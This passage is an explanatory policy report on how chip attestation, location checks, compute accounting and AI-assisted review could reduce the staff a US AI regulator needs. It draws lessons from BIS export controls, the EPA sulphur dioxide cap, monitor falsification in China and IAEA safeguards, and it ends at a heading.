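# Hardware mechanisms and AI-assisted review as substitutes for regulator headcount

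## What the regulator's staff do, and when a machine reduces their number

Governments that want to control the most capable AI systems have two main legal tools. A *licensing regime* requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing certain AI models. A *compute cap* limits the computation that may go into a training run, or that an actor may use in a given period. Lawmakers usually express these caps in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and an AI chip performs trillions of them every second.

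Both tools need people to run them. Staff have to know which companies and data centres fall under the rule, visit them, check the numbers they report, read the documents they submit, test their models and take violators to court. Researchers and officials have proposed three substitutes for part of that staff: chips that prove where they are or what they ran, software that adds up compute automatically, and AI models that review what developers submit. Each would take over particular tasks rather than an employee's whole job. How much work there is to do depends first of all on the law.

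### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 the US Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. They find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ over who does the evaluating and whether a developer has to wait for permission.

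Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Independent verification organisations outside the government would carry out the evaluations behind each approval.

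The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even for internal use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, all of which somebody has to administer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious such input, so a future regulator could probably cap it under this clause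 without going back to Congress.

Most of the SAFE measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is moving. The agency would have only those 18 months to find and hire its evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act imposes the lightest requirements on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers may exceed this threshold, but they then take on duties that grow with the size of the developer.

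- A *large* developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it keeps to the framework.
- A *very large* developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. A licensed verification organisation also assesses whether its framework and its practices are good enough.

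All three bills apply mainly when a finished model goes into use. A stricter proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would apply before training. As described in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would have complete access to the companies' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Such a law needs far more inspection than a release check does, because officials have to detect undeclared training runs.

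### Private auditors and the government's own staff

Verification organisations spare the government from assessing each developer itself, but they are also a new kind of company for it to regulate. Under the July FRONTIER text, an applicant for a verification licence submits a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, how it will keep up with the technology, its subcontractors, and its personnel's qualifications. Commerce officials must find every element of the plan adequate and determine that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. After granting a licence, they receive the organisation's assessment reports, and they must revoke the licence if the organisation departs from its plan, loses its independence or falls behind the technology.

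One ground for revoking an organisation's licence is that models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. An agency that relied wholly on the verifiers' own reports could hardly ever establish this. The agency therefore needs at least a few people who can assess a frontier model themselves, even though the arrangement was meant to reduce its need for such scarce staff.

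Supporters of the bill still see a gain in capacity. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers", saying that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He may be right about speed, but such a market would do little to change the total number of specialists, whether the government or the developer pays them. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill also assigns another public body, the Government Accountability Office, to monitor whether the market has enough capacity. Demand for auditors is already rising, before any of the bills has passed. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

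*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a blueprint with a similar design, argues for the opposite choice. It argues that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from nothing. It also argues that a check before release is effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep pace with releases, a point that applies to every bill here. An understaffed agency either delays every model or approves models without adequate review.

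### Six tasks

The work these laws create falls into six tasks. The table pairs each with its proposed substitute. A *filing* here means any document a developer must submit, such as a compute declaration, a test report or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). A *chip-hour* is one AI chip running for one hour.

| Task | What the staff do | Proposed substitute | What people would still do |
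|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping registers | List the developers, data centres and chips under the rule, and update the list as chips change hands | Chips that sign a statement of their identity | Enter older chips by hand; trace missing ones |
| Inspecting sites | Visit data centres and compare what stands there with the register | Chips that prove roughly where they are | Visit the sites where chips give no answer or the wrong one |
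| Checking compute reports | Compare declared compute with logs, power use and chip counts | Software that adds up chip-hours; signed records of what chips ran | Settle gaps and disputed figures |
| Reading filings | Check submissions for gaps, errors and weak arguments | AI models that review documents | Decide on the licence and defend the decision |
| Testing models | Probe a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | AI models that run and grade tests, in part | Design the tests and interpret odd results |
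| Investigating and prosecuting | Interview witnesses, collect evidence, bring charges | None | Nearly all of it |

Machines are best suited to replacing staff when the question is narrow and there are many cases. For example, a regulator might need to know whether each of hundreds of thousands of chips is in Malaysia or in China, which is a question with a definite answer. Machines are less suited to judging whether a safety case is convincing, because that question has no definite answer and a developer may submit only a handful of safety cases a year.

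AI review and hardware mechanisms can each do only part of the work of model testing. AI models can already run and grade large batteries of tests, which saves staff hours, but a regulator that leaves the grading to a model has to test that model too. Chips could help with a smaller problem by producing a signed record that the model in use is the one the evaluators examined.

Hardware mechanisms and AI-assisted review can create more work for investigators. A chip that responds from the wrong country, or a compute report with inconsistent figures, is only a lead. An official still has to find out whether the cause was smuggling, a broken server or a clerical error, and then prove it to the standard a court requires. An agency that automated its registers and compute checks but kept the same number of investigators would probably have a larger backlog of leads.

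### Attestation, trusted execution environments and firmware

The hardware proposals rely on three technologies. One is *attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, and an outsider can check that statement. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To request an attestation, the regulator's server sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs the fingerprint together with the number, and returns both. The server then checks the signature against the certificate and looks up the fingerprint in a list of approved software. Because the number changes with each request, an operator cannot pass off an old answer as a current one.

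A valid reply shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software, but it gives the regulator no information about chips that never reply. The fingerprint of a training program also doesn't show whether a run is permitted, since the same program can train a small model or a forbidden large one.

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The processor encrypts the memory this part uses and blocks other programs, including the operating system, from accessing it. A program that measures compute could run there on the developer's own machines. The developer should be unable to tamper with the measurement, and the regulator would not see the developer's trade secrets. However, security researchers have repeatedly broken such environments, in several cases by attaching equipment to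 the machine, and a data centre's operator always has physical access to its machines.

*Firmware* is the low-level software, usually signed by the manufacturer, that controls a chip. It starts before any other program and on many designs helps produce the attestation. A well-protected chip accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, so its owner cannot simply install a version that gives false readings. However, whoever holds the signing key can issue an update that changes what every chip in the field reports. A regulator with few staff that relies on this protection therefore has to place a great deal of trust in one company instead of trusting each of many data-centre operators.

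### Staffing at the Bureau of Industry and Security

The nearest existing model for such a regulator is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on AI chips. It already does most of the six tasks for exported goods: it keeps lists, reads licence applications, checks on buyers abroad and investigates violations. BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, including 218 in licensing and 247 in enforcement, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Most of the other 120 were in a newer office that deals with foreign threats to the communications technology supply chain, and the rest were in management. At the end of that year, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant.

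These staff cover every controlled export, from firearms to radar, not just AI chips. BIS gained 182 positions between fiscal 2013 and 2024, but 104 went to the supply-chain office, 76 to enforcement, and only one to licensing.

BIS processed 24,782 licence applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, a rise of 53%. That is about 114 applications per licensing position in 2013 and about 174 in 2023. If every position were filled and each person spent 1,800 working hours a year only reading applications, they would have had almost 16 hours for each one in 2013 and a little over 10 in 2023. The true figures must be lower, since the same staff also write regulations and work with foreign governments.

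In enforcement, by contrast, staffing grew about as fast as the workload. An *end-use check* is a visit by an official to confirm that an exported item is where the licence says it should be and is used for the stated purpose; BIS also makes some of these checks before it grants a licence. The number of checks rose by 46%, from 1,033 to 1,509, while enforcement positions rose by 44%, leaving about six checks per position in both years. Two points in time, with the staffing figure a year later than the workload figure, are too few to establish a general rule. But the pattern is what one would expect if staff can hurry paperwork under pressure but cannot hurry a visit to a warehouse abroad. It suggests that using a machine to remove the need for a visit saves staff hours, whereas using one to speed up reading may only restore time that the readers had already lost.

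There is no record of how long any of these tasks takes. GAO notes that BIS's workload figures omit the time and number of staff each activity requires. BIS last made a bureau-wide assessment with such times in 2016, and the plan does not appear in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS drew up a new assessment in March 2024 and said it was based on a staffing model, but did not include the model in the material it gave GAO. BIS can't say how many people a new machine would replace because it does not know how many hours the work takes now.

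A shared database would save some of those hours without relying on an AI model's judgement. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review them in a classified one. Background reports on foreign buyers are on a separate site, which only a limited number of the other departments' staff can open. Energy officials told GAO that searching these systems takes a lot of time. Officials from the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to trigger the dispute procedure, in which everyone can see the information. A shared database would also end that practice.

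### The staffing formula

GAO's method for assessing a workload is to list the activities, how often each occurs and how long each takes. For a single task done by hand, this is one multiplication:

**Hours by hand = N × h**

Here *N* is the number of cases in a year and *h* the hours a person spends on each. When a machine looks at every case first, three kinds of work remain:

**Hours with a machine = (flagged cases × hours per flag) + (audited share of cleared cases × cleared cases × h) + fixed hours**

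The *flag rate* is the share of cases that the system passes to a person. The system clears the rest, and staff recheck a sample of those by hand to find what it misses. The fixed hours are spent running, testing and updating the system, and they hardly depend on the number of cases.

To illustrate the formula, suppose an agency receives 10,000 cases a year, each case takes a person 20 hours, and each employee works 1,800 hours a year. A flagged case takes 40 hours, because flagged cases tend to be difficult and the reviewer has to work out why the system flagged them. The system itself requires a fixed 18,000 staff hours a year, or ten full-time employees.

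| Arrangement | Flagged cases (hours) | Rechecks of cleared cases (hours) | Fixed hours | Total hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | – | 200,000 | 111 |
| 3% flagged, 1% of cleared cases audited | 12,000 | 1,940 | 18,000 | 31,940 | 18 |
| 20% flagged, 1% of cleared cases audited | 80,000 | 1,600 | 18,000 | 99,600 | 55 |
| 3% flagged, every cleared case rechecked | 12,000 | 194,000 | 18,000 | 224,000 | 124 |

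The last row applies when the law, a court or caution requires a person to recheck every case in full. The machine then saves no work, and the agency in this example needs 13 more people than before. The agency might have staff glance at each result instead, but people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly (*automation bias*), so the glances may add hours without adding much safety.

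Between the extremes, the flag rate matters most. Each additional percentage point adds about 3,980 hours of work, or a little over two staff, and at a flag rate of about 45% the saving disappears. A vendor's claim that its system reads a filing in seconds is therefore of little use for planning. The agency needs to know how many filings the system will flag and how long a person will spend on each.

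The savings also depend on the number of cases. At a 3% flag rate, the machine in the example saves about 18.6 hours per case, so it takes nearly a thousand cases a year to offset the 18,000 fixed hours. Chip registers and location checks would easily produce that many, but safety cases from five developers would not. Each safety case takes much longer to read, but fifty of them at 400 hours each would take 20,000 hours in total, and a system with the same fixed hours would use nine tenths of that before staff reviewed any flagged files. A simpler tool that helps human readers might still be worth having for safety cases, but it would replace only part of a small team.

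The formula includes staff hours but not mistakes, and auditing a larger share of cleared cases reveals more mistakes but takes more hours. Suppose that 1% of the 9,700 cleared cases in the 18-person arrangement hide a violation, which makes 97 violations. The auditors recheck 97 cases chosen at random. Even if they recognise every violation they see, they have a better than one-in-three chance of finding none, and the agency could then easily conclude that its system misses nothing. If they audited a tenth of the cleared cases, they would expect to find about ten violations, but the agency would need 27 staff instead of 18.

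## Smokestack monitors and the US cap on sulphur dioxide

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, has capped emissions of sulphur dioxide (SO₂) since 1995. Burning coal and oil releases this gas, which makes rain acidic. Instruments measure the emissions, and software does most of the checking. The program has run long enough to provide real figures for several terms in the staffing formula.

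The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a limited number of *allowances* each year, each permitting one ton of SO₂ emissions. Power companies may trade them or save them for later years, but once a year every plant must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emitted. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) lists 3,236 generating units at 1,135 power plants under the cap in 2023, and puts power-plant emissions in 2022 at 852,000 tons, 93% below 1995. The cap accounts for only part of this drop, since other pollution rules apply to the same plants and many companies switched from coal to gas. A regulator short of staff can learn more from how EPA tracks emissions than from the drop itself.

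### From the stack to the allowance account

On a typical coal-fired unit, an analyser measures the concentration of SO₂ in the smokestack while another instrument measures how fast the gas flows. Together with the computer that records their readings, they make up a *continuous emissions monitoring system*. A fixed conversion factor turns the two readings into a weight:

**Pounds of SO₂ per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration (parts per million) × flow (cubic feet per hour)**

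A unit whose flue gas contains 500 parts per million of sulphur dioxide and flows at 50 million cubic feet an hour emits 4,150 pounds of the pollutant an hour. That is just over two tons, so the unit uses about two allowances every hour. The plant must test a new monitoring system before its readings count. If the system passes, EPA approves it within 120 days of receiving a complete application, according to the rule text reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher.

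Only about one in seven units measures SO₂ in this way. EPA's *Acid Rain Program under Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*, a 2025 filing that estimates the programme's paperwork, counts 460 units with a full set of monitors. More than 2,600 others, which burn gas or oil, meter their fuel and calculate SO₂ from its sulphur content. The remaining 150 emit so little that EPA lets them estimate their emissions with standard factors. EPA thus requires the most expensive instruments only where a simpler method would not be adequate.

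The plant's computer stores a value for every hour of operation. Each quarter the company sends EPA an electronic file of these values, along with a signed certification from a named representative. Before sending it, the company can run the file through EPA's own software, which applies more than 1,000 quality checks. The plant's staff therefore find most errors while they can still correct them, and EPA spends no time on them. After submission EPA runs further electronic audits, sends queries to the plant and publishes the data.

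A separate system holds the allowance accounts. EPA's *Acid Rain Program*, an older overview, describes a 60-day grace period after the end of each year in which plants can still buy any allowances they lack. Companies can then run the final comparison of tons emitted and allowances themselves, and in early May EPA runs it for those that have not.

A plant that emits more sulphur dioxide than its allowances cover owes a fine for each excess ton, which the 1990 law set at $2,000, rising with inflation. The plant must pay without waiting for EPA to demand it, and must also give up further allowances to cover the excess. Officials don't have to prove intent or negotiate an amount, so a routine shortfall takes very little time from investigators and prosecutors, whose work no machine can replace.

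EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) records that 100% of facilities held enough allowances for 2022. This is weaker evidence that automatic enforcement works than it looks, because EPA's paperwork filing refers to an "abundance of available Acid Rain allowances", and a plant has little reason to break a cap it can meet cheaply.

### Making a broken monitor expensive

Plants own and maintain the monitors that determine how many allowances they owe. EPA relies on two rules to keep the readings honest.

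One is a periodic test against an independent method. Once or twice a year, a testing team brings its own instruments to the stack and takes at least nine readings alongside the plant's monitor. The test produces a single figure:

**Relative accuracy = (average difference + statistical margin) ÷ average reading of the testers' instruments**

An SO₂ monitor normally fails if this figure exceeds 10%, and its readings are then invalid until it passes again. If a monitor passes but reads consistently low, the plant must scale up the monitor's later readings. The plant usually hires the testers under a fixed-price contract, which is an obvious weak point, and EPA staff spend some of their time overseeing testing firms and the calibration gases they use.

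The other rule requires a plant to fill each hour without valid data with a substitute value, which becomes less favourable to the plant as the monitor's record gets worse. If those hours counted as zero, a plant could save allowances by switching its monitor off. *Availability* in the table is the share of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours for which the monitor gave valid data. The tiers come from eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the current text of the federal rule.

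| Availability of the SO₂ monitor | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
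| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same |

Suppose the unit in the earlier example has a maximum potential concentration of 1,500 parts per million, three times its usual reading. If its monitor's availability falls below 80%, each missing hour counts as about six tons instead of two, and the company must surrender about 415 extra allowances for a hundred missing hours. The company therefore has a reason to repair the monitor quickly, and EPA doesn't need to send anyone to find out why it stopped.

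EPA (2021) examined 181 million hourly values from 2015 to 2019 and found that plants had substituted only 0.6% of them to fill gaps. About two fifths of the substitutes came from the harshest methods, which are likely to overstate emissions. These numbers fit the incentive that EPA describes, although reliable equipment would produce them too.

Under the rule, a plant with a good record could still lose a few hours of data while its emissions ran high, and then report the average of the lower-emission hours on either side. Units with pollution controls have less room to do this, because their owners must show that the controls were working at the time. The rule also deters less when allowances are cheap, because the plant pays in allowances.

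### Hours at the agency and at the plants

The 2025 filing gives an unusually detailed account of the official work that automation has left over.

| Remaining work | Official hours a year |
|---|---|
| Reviewing quarterly emissions reports (12,972 reports at one hour each) | 12,972 |
| Issuing and recording permits, mostly in state and local agencies | 2,053 |
| Auditing monitors in the field (about five visits) | 175 |
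| Overseeing calibration gases and testing firms | 140 |
| Running the yearly allowance auction | 66 |
| Reviewing plans for nitrogen oxides, a second pollutant | 64 |
| Entering allowance forms that arrive on paper | 6 |
| **Total** | **15,476** |

At 1,800 hours a year per person, the total is between eight and nine full-time employees. EPA also pays a contractor about $2.5 million a year to run the data system, more than the $1.5 million it estimates for all the labour in the table.

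The allowance accounts are the clearest case of automation eliminating staff work. EPA expects about 517 private transfers a year, of which only five arrive on paper, and the rest take no staff time. For emissions reports, EPA still allows an hour of staff time each after a thousand automated checks, and these reviews make up more than four fifths of the remaining work. The agency has made each review short, but staff still review every report, not just those the software flags.

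EPA has never run this cap by hand, so there is no earlier headcount to compare against. A rough alternative is the staff EPA would need to audit every unit in the field once a year. At the 35 hours it budgets for each audit, 3,243 units would take about 113,500 hours, or 63 employees. Even then, EPA would know only what each monitor did on the day of the visit, and it would still have to work out how many tons each unit emitted during the rest of the year.

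The count of nine employees leaves out the lawyers who would take a falsification case to court, the officials who write the rules and the state inspectors who make their own visits. It omits them because the filing exists to satisfy a law on paperwork. EPA expects each state or local permitting authority to make up to ten field audits a year, which could easily exceed EPA's own five.

Much of the labour has moved to the companies. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) puts their burden at 1,760,519 hours and $286 million a year, including $123 million for equipment, contractors and upkeep. They spend about 114 hours for every hour of officials' time in the table. Some of this work covers nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, which the same systems measure. Nearly three quarters of the hours go into testing and maintaining the monitors. For a unit with a full set of monitors,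 EPA estimates that this work takes 530 hours a year and costs roughly $111,000 in labour, equipment and upkeep, excluding the cost of preparing reports, which a power station can afford. A regulator that copied the arrangement would move most of the cost off its own budget, and it would need a law that made the companies pay.

People also still decide which plants the cap covers. The programme applies to plants that generate electricity for sale. *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that in July 2026 EPA issued guidance excluding "islanded" power plants, which run separately from the public grid. Some of these plants supply data centres. However good its thousand checks are, the software can add up emissions only from registered units.

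Because the programme has so few specialists, a reorganisation matters more than it would in a large inspectorate. EPA's notice lists the Office of Atmospheric Protection's Clean Air and Power Division as the programme's contact. *EPA launches air office revamp amid deregulatory push* (Reilly and Bogardus, 2025) reports that EPA told staff in September 2025 that it would eliminate two of the air office's four main branches. One was the Office of Atmospheric Protection, according to E&E News' *EPA advances restructuring, moves Energy Star program*. The monitors will keep sending data regardless of who receives it, but someone has to keep the checks up to date and recognise when a plausible-looking file is wrong.

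### Falsified readings in China

China has tried automatic monitoring where city leaders had strong reasons to report low pollution. Since 2005 the central government has judged these leaders partly on environmental targets, and for years their cities also controlled the air-quality readings. The government then automated the monitoring stations, on different days in different cities.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used those dates to estimate how far off the old figures had been. They ran 654 regression discontinuity analyses, which compare readings just before and just after a sharp change. Actual pollution is unlikely to jump on the day a new monitor starts, so a sudden rise in reported pollution suggests a change in the reporting. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately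 and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that they learned something from the new readings.

Part of the jump may come from better equipment, since an old instrument can read low without anyone cheating. Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information biased and imperfect. Still, such a large, sudden rise across so many comparisons is strong evidence that automation removed a large error, and deliberate under-reporting is the most likely source of much of it.

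Local officials could still interfere with the air around the instrument. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of Chinese air monitoring, mentions concerns that local governments sprayed water near the stations to lower the readings. In 2016 the central government transferred control of data collection from the cities to third-party operators. That helps only if the operators stay independent of the cities, which the study examines.

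Power plants are a harder problem, because the company that emits the gas also has the monitor on its premises. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared such monitors with satellite readings. In July 2014 China lowered the SO₂ limit for existing coal plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the "key regions", which are heavily polluted and populous. The researchers collected hourly monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces, and compared 35 of them with satellite readings. These plants were relatively isolated, each with at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 kilometres, so a satellite reading of the surrounding area would mostly reflect that plant. The researchers then estimated how much the monitor and satellite readings each changed after the limit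 changed, allowing for the season, the weather and differences between plants.

Outside the key regions, the two sources broadly agreed. The monitors showed a fall of 33 log points (a logarithmic measure close to a percentage for small changes) and the satellite a fall of 21. In the key regions, where the new limit was hardest to meet, the monitors showed a fall of 51 log points, or about 40%, while the satellite showed practically no change.

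Plants may have falsified their data, or they may have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor, which would also mislead the regulator. Karplus and colleagues looked for signs that nearby factories had increased their emissions and found none. Gaps in the data also looked suspicious, because plants in the key regions often reported much better compliance after a gap, which lasted 19 days on average. Elsewhere, compliance changed little after such gaps.

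The key-region estimate rests on only 190 monthly observations, and its margins of error are wide, so the true gap between monitor and satellite readings could be much smaller. Not every plant cheated, since nearly half of the key-region plants were still reporting emissions above the new limit by mid-2016. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation is plausible but far from universal.

Even so, Chinese plants that could not meet the standard had a reason to falsify their data, because the fines for doing so had historically been lower than the fines for breaking the standard. Under the American missing-data rule, a 19-day gap would have forced the plant to report at least the 90th percentile of its recent readings. Automatic instruments removed much of the error in the city figures, but at the power plants their value depended on who had access to them and on the penalty for a false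 reading or a gap.

### Cameras and seals in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors assume that the operator may try to deceive them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material, then attach seals that reveal whether anyone has opened a container. They also install cameras in tamper-resistant housings to watch places such as spent-fuel ponds. In some facilities, the cameras and electronic seals send encrypted data to the agency remotely.

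Remote monitoring saves inspectors' time mostly by replacing visits between full inventories. The IAEA traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of spent fuel within three months, which meant about four visits a year to a power reactor, partly to collect recordings and check seals. With a remote link, the agency can drop up to three of those visits. If each took two inspectors one day, dropping three would save six inspection days per reactor each year, less the time analysts spend looking at the images. Facilities that handle separated plutonium need far more frequent checks because a country could turn it into a weapon much faster, so the potential saving there is larger.

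Inspectors still travel to verify the yearly inventory, replace seals, repair equipment and find out why a camera went dark. They also make some visits at short notice so an operator cannot plan around the cameras. A power plant that loses its SO₂ data can substitute a high number and pay for those emissions, but inspectors who lose sight of a fuel pond may have to count the fuel again, because no substitute number can show that it is still there.

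### From tons of gas to chip-hours

Like the SO₂ cap, a compute cap limits a quantity that instruments can measure, either FLOP or chip-hours. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, which relatively few sites can house, so a regulator would probably have fewer places to monitor than EPA's 1,135 power plants. The regulator could also adopt the SO₂ program's system of quarterly files, automated checks before submission and fines set by formula.

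The missing-data rule could also be applied to AI chips. A chip that sent no valid record for an hour would count as having trained a model at full speed for that hour. Suppose 5,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, sent no valid records for 90 days. The developer would have to report about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for them, nearly two fifths of the 10²⁶ threshold in the FRONTIER Act. That would give it a strong reason to keep sending records. The rule would work less well against a developer that preferred to accept the penalty, and the regulator would need to know how many chips there were.

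Chip use is harder to classify than SO₂ emissions. A ton of SO₂ counts against the cap whatever the plant was doing when it emitted it. A chip-hour may go into a forbidden training run, a permitted one, a scientific simulation or answers to customers' questions, and the same chip can switch between them within minutes. A cap on all computing would avoid the problem but would also restrict much harmless work. A cap on training alone requires evidence of what the chips ran. Compute accounting tries to get around this difficulty by explaining enough of the chip-hours that too few are left for a forbidden run.

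A regulator of compute also lacks an outside measurement as good as the satellite's. An electricity meter shows how much power a data centre draws, and aerial images show roughly how large it is, so both can expose a site that falsely claims to be idle, but neither can show whether the chips are training a model or serving one. If a developer's own records of this were false, the regulator could not check them against independent measurements the way Karplus and colleagues did for the coal plants.

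Annual settlement also works better for sulphur dioxide than for AI training. A power plant that emits too much in March can buy allowances the following winter, keeping the programme's total within the cap. A developer that exceeds a training limit has the finished model, which it can copy or release before the next quarterly report is due. A compute regulator would need records during the training run and someone on duty with the authority to stop it.

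## Location checks on exported AI chips

A regulator has to know where AI chips are before it can measure what they do. US export officials already face this problem because the US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions partly through on-site end-use checks abroad. *Ping-based location verification* would replace many of those visits with a timed message to the chip.

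Smugglers have moved many chips despite the restrictions. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a common unit for chips of different power. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. The two figures are compatible, since one newer chip can count as several H100s.

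Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, and Epoch AI infers the rest. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher whom Tavenner interviews, says that a lot depends on whether 50% or 90% of smuggling stays hidden. The documented cases imply a total of about 600,000 if 50% is hidden, and about three million, far above Epoch AI's range, if 90% is.

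Trade records reveal only a little of the chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes paying $1.7 million for 56 chips, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips. BIS has few people in the region to look for other shipments. A single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

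### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based verification adds a clock to attestation:

1. The operator of the system sets up *landmark servers*, which are trusted computers at known addresses near the places where chips may lawfully be.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts timing.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
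5. Software converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

**Greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds to reach the chip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

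These delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away. The operator can send a hundred pings and keep the fastest reply, which removes many false alarms without taking any staff time.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in a data centre across the strait in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there if its reply arrives within 10 milliseconds. This holds even if the smugglers have a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because a signal could then travel only 1,500 kilometres each way in that time.

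The smugglers could instead leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. This computer does not have the chip's key, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, and wait for the signature. The round trip over fibre adds at least 26 milliseconds, so the reply fails the test.

Location is harder to check in Hanoi, which is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within roughly 1.3 milliseconds to exclude China. A data centre in the same city can reply that quickly over a direct connection, but a few slow routers would use up all of that time. The operator would need more servers near such borders, and officials would probably have more failed checks to explain.

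Several servers can narrow the location further, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on locating internet addresses, points out that older methods dealt mainly with noise and were very vulnerable to participants who deliberately broke the rules. Its protocols add signatures to the pings and are designed to give a correct location even if a large fraction of the participants lie. A regulator might need this if it relied on other companies' landmark servers.

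Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. This is usually accurate enough for export control, because officials need to know which country a chip is in. A domestic compute cap would need greater accuracy, because a regulator would want to assign each chip to a particular data centre, and data centres are often close together.

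GPS is much more precise than delay-based checks but easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives that weakness as a reason to prefer delay-based checks, and concludes that chip companies could soon introduce them purely in software.

### Fake servers at an inspection

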